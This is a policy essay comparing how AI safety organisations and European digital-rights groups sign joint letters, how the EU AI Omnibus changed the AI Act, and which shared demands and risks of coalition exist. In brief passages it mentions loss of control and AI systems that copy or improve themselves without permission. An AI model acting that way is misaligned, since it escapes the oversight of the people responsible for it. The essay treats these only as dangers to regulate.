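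In September 2025 CeSIA and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. About 100 organisations have signed, and roughly 30 of them work mainly on AI safety or catastrophic risk. EDRi, noyb, the Chaos Computer Club, AlgorithmWatch and the FSFE have not signed. Paradigm Initiative, which campaigns for digital rights across Africa, has signed, so the gap may be partly European.

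Some European privacy specialists signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines as individuals. Its *Individual Signatories* list includes Joe Cannataci, a former UN special rapporteur on privacy, and Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority. The head of MIRI also signed, as did Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence.

A month later, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. People sign as individuals, so the statement gives little evidence of where organisations stand. One exception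 is the campaign group Ekō, whose own petition supplied 5,000 of the first 71,390 signatures. The total has since passed 134,000.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) combines more of both sides' demands. It repeats the call for a ban on superintelligence and opposes AI monopolies. It also says that people should be able to correct and delete their personal data in AI training sets, which is close to what noyb demanded of OpenAI. FLI, PauseAI, ControlAI and CeSIA signed it, as did Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, as an individual. The five European digital-rights groups missing from the red-lines call did not sign this declaration either.

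By contrast, digital-rights groups signed the letters against the Digital Omnibus without any of the AI safety groups named here. European Civic Forum's *Joint letter* (2025), dated 13 November, had 127 signatories, and the list in EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* has 133. The signatories include noyb, the Chaos Computer Club and AlgorithmWatch. In spring 2026, 40 organisations signed Amnesty International's *Open Letter* on the AI part of the package, and none of them was a safety group.

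| Text | AI safety groups that signed | Digital-rights groups that signed | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act statement, November 2021 | FLI | EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Chaos Computer Club | noyb, FSFE |
| Letter on the Code of Practice, March 2025 | The Future Society, Pour Demain | CDT Europe, ARTICLE 19 | EDRi, noyb, AlgorithmWatch, FLI |
| Red-lines call, September 2025 | About 30, including PauseAI | Paradigm Initiative | EDRi, noyb, Chaos Computer Club, AlgorithmWatch, FSFE |
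| Digital Omnibus letter, November 2025 | None | EDRi, noyb, Chaos Computer Club, AlgorithmWatch | FLI, PauseAI, The Future Society, FSFE |
| Pro-Human Declaration, March 2026 | FLI, PauseAI, ControlAI, CeSIA | None of the five main European groups | EDRi, noyb, Chaos Computer Club, AlgorithmWatch, FSFE |
| AI Omnibus letter, spring 2026 | None | EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Access Now | FLI, PauseAI, The Future Society, noyb |

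A few organisations appear in both circles. The CyberPeace Institute, Ekō and Psst.org, which helps whistleblowers in technology companies, all signed the November letter. The CyberPeace Institute also signed the red-lines call, and Psst.org signed the Pro-Human Declaration.

One missing name means little, but the pattern over six texts is unlikely to be chance. It doesn't show hostility, because organisers tend to send drafts to people they already know. Some of the groups did have contact, though, since five organisations, including ARTICLE 19 and CDT Europe, signed the March 2025 letter with The Future Society and later signed the November letter without it.

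### What the AI Omnibus changed

The November letter was about a law that both sides had helped to shape. The Digital Omnibus had one part on the AI Act and another on data protection and related rules. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) reports that the Council approved the AI part on 29 June 2026. That part took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply.

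Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software. For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. AI in machinery now comes mainly under machinery law. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* says this law was never designed to cover risks to fundamental rights. For example, a program that sets the pace of work in a warehouse can harm people without physically injuring them.

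The Commission had also wanted to let companies stop registering systems they themselves had judged not to be high-risk. Parliament and the Council kept the public register but reduced what companies must enter in it. They made it easier to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias. They also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

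*Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that nothing already in force was rolled back, which makes "the AI Act was delayed" a poor summary. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for general-purpose models kept their timetable and the AI Office gained a larger role in enforcement. The chapter that AI safety groups had worked on fared much better than the one digital-rights groups had worked on.

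Neither side publicly did much to defend the chapter of the AI Act that the other cared about. No safety group signed either letter, although some may have objected in meetings or in their own submissions. The digital-rights groups asked the Commission not to reopen any part of the Act, and leaving it closed would also have protected the rules on general-purpose models. But their examples came from surveillance, welfare decisions and data protection, and AlgorithmWatch's summary of a joint analysis by nine organisations doesn't mention general-purpose models.

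The comparison is a little unfair to the safety groups, because their chapter didn't need rescuing and the digital-rights groups never had to choose whether to defend it. Still, the safety groups had a reason of their own to help. AlgorithmWatch warns that if lawmakers reopen laws before they apply, powerful companies can treat implementation as "a second chance to weaken rules they dislike". The rules on general-purpose models could be the next to be reopened. The postponed duties also include human oversight, robustness and monitoring, which safety researchers would presumably want in any AI system that a hospital or police force relies on.

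### Demands that both sides could make

#### Regulators, auditors and whistleblowers

The two sides could most easily campaign together for more staff at regulators. The AI Office has far fewer people than the Code's chairs wanted, and the 2021 signatories asked for well-resourced enforcement. But safety groups mostly want engineers in Brussels who can test the largest models, while digital-rights groups also need investigators in national authorities who can examine a welfare office. Each side would have to ask for the staff the other wants and accept that a tight budget might then fund fewer of its own.

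Independent audits would give both sides evidence that they now get only if a company agrees. METR could publish its review of Anthropic's risk report because Anthropic didn't use its veto. If auditors whom the company hadn't chosen had a legal right of access, safety researchers could look for dangerous behaviour and digital-rights groups could look for discrimination. Roytburg and Miller suggest a combined test of whether a model resists attempts to get round its safeguards and treats different groups fairly.

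The safety side would have to give up some of the auditors' time, and the digital-rights side would have to accept that some findings, such as how to make a model help with a pathogen, stay secret. Digital-rights groups also disagree with each other about priorities here. An auditor often needs to know people's ethnicity to check whether a system discriminates by it, and AlgorithmWatch worries about the new permission to use such data.

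AI safety researchers are also interested in audits. Among the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class as bridging AI safety and AI ethics, 13 of the 38 from safety dealt with public oversight, including audits and incident reports, compared with one of the 21 from ethics. The numbers are small and describe academics, but they suggest that digital-rights groups would find willing partners among safety researchers.

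Campaigning together for whistleblower protection would require even fewer concessions. The same law can protect an employee who reveals a hidden risk assessment and one who reveals an illegal use of personal data. Since August 2026 EU rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but someone who reports a danger that breaks no law may get no protection. The AI Whistleblower Initiative signed the red-lines call, so each side already has a specialist organisation to work with. The two sides would have to agree on what a whistleblower may give to the press and what should go only to a regulator. A biosecurity researcher will want to reserve more for regulators than a hacker will.

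#### Agents with fewer permissions

Both sides could ask for the default that Whittaker and Tiwari proposed, which keeps agents out of sensitive apps unless the user lets them in, but they would probably disagree about records. Safety researchers want a detailed log of what an agent did to help reconstruct accidents, but such a log would also record much of the user's private life. Keeping the log on the user's device would protect privacy, but the maker might then miss a fault shared by thousands of agents. A reasonable compromise would be to store the full log locally and let users send in the relevant part after an incident. Safety researchers would lose some early warnings, and privacy campaigners would have to accept that the log exists.

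#### Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons

Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 the company refused to remove these restrictions. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter urging their own companies to keep the same limits, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Anthropic, which employs many AI safety researchers, was defending something that privacy campaigners care about deeply.

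But European campaigners have reason to want more protection than Anthropic defended. A limit on *domestic* surveillance protects people in the United States but not people in Vienna. A restriction in a contract also lasts only as long as the company wants it and can insist on it. The AI Act doesn't provide the missing protection, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

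Both sides could therefore campaign for a treaty or national laws. The red-lines organisers give bans on AI for mass surveillance and on weapons that kill without meaningful human control as examples of what governments might agree on. But they don't ask signatories to endorse any particular ban, and surveillance seems to have become less prominent since. The organisers report that the same six subjects came up at each of their workshops, including loss of control, autonomous weapons and children's safety, but not mass surveillance.

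EDRi could reasonably make opposition to surveillance a condition of joining a shared campaign. The safety groups would then have to oppose some monitoring that their own members favour, or at least explain how watching chatbot users for signs of terrorism differs from mass surveillance. In return, digital-rights groups would support bans on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without permission, a danger some of them have called science fiction.

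#### Concentrated power

Both sides fear that a few companies or governments will control the most capable AI. The Pro-Human Declaration opposes AI monopolies and undue corporate influence over regulation, and hardly anyone in either community would disagree.

The two sides agree less on remedies. Free-software advocates want to spread power by publishing models, while many safety researchers want to keep the most dangerous ones in a few secure places. In the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined closely, some researchers discuss open models mainly as a misuse risk, while others worry about who controls AI and who can afford it.

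A workable joint demand would have to leave aside the dispute over open weights. For instance, governments could publish their contracts with AI companies, including any limits on use, and competition authorities could examine the deals through which large technology companies finance AI developers. These measures would not stop a determined coup or satisfy someone who wants every model to be free, but they would make it harder for a company and a ministry to make a secret agreement.

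### The case for staying apart

Digital-rights groups have good reasons to be wary of all this. One is co-optation, in which a stronger partner uses a weaker one's reputation for its own ends. FLI has far more money than most European digital-rights groups, and those groups' funders already complain that officials may mistake FLI's position for that of civil society as a whole. EDRi's name on FLI's letters would make that mistake more likely. In its superintelligence statement, FLI lists lost civil liberties among people's concerns but demands only the ban. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people can cite another community's concerns as cover without changing their own priorities. Sceptics will also notice that Kasirzadeh, who argues for cooperation, is affiliated with Google DeepMind as well as a university.

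Groups that campaign together for "safety" may disagree about what it means. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls safety a boundary object, an idea that lets different groups work together because each can interpret it in its own way. For example, American limits on chip exports appeal both to officials who want to stay ahead of China and to people who fear advanced AI, even though rising tension with China could make a catastrophe more likely. Wang thinks this vagueness can serve particular commercial and political interests and shut down debate about whom safety is for. A coalition for "safe AI" could therefore end up supporting its most powerful member's definition of the term.

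Another drawback is that the demands are weaker. The 2021 signatories named the practices they wanted to outlaw, such as facial recognition in public places. The Pro-Human Declaration contains no such list. It states that AI "must not curtail individual liberty", which a police force could accept and still install cameras. Vague wording helps hold together a coalition that includes trade unions, evangelical Christians and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Organisations that defend migrants or sex workers, several of which signed EDRi's letters, might reasonably refuse to appear beside him.

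Joint campaigns would have drawbacks for safety groups too. PauseAI could hardly ask for a halt if it had to agree every text with people who doubt that superintelligence is possible. CeSIA and The Future Society have persuaded former heads of state and Nobel laureates to sign a short text about red lines, but some of them might not have signed if it had included a long list of demands about data protection.

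Separate research also catches more mistakes. Ethics researchers documented discrimination while safety researchers were thinking about superintelligence, and safety researchers worked on loss of control when there was hardly any evidence for it. A merged field with one set of funders and reviewers might have dropped one of those subjects as a distraction from the other. Two groups that distrust each other are more likely to find flaws in each other's tests.

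These are strong arguments against merging the two communities, but weaker ones against signing a letter about whistleblowers. To limit the damage, the 2021 signatories added a note saying that the statement was their "baseline agreement" and didn't restrict members who wanted more. FLI could sign on those terms and keep warning about superintelligence, and the Chaos Computer Club could sign without saying anything about it. Groups that fear co-optation could also insist on drafting the text jointly, as EDRi and its partners did in 2021, since an organisation that only adds its name at the end has little influence over the wording.

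The two sides could campaign together now, because the data-protection part of the Digital Omnibus is still before Parliament and the Council. On 19 November 2026 a coalition of civil-society groups, trade unions, researchers and companies urged both institutions not to weaken people's rights. In *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), published by the French human rights league (LDH), the coalition calls the race for AI data a pretext for loosening the rules. Many safety researchers say something similar about the race to build superintelligence. Supporting the appeal would take a safety group's time for a law that does little to prevent loss of control, but it would give EDRi a reason to help if companies try to reopen the rules on general-purpose models.
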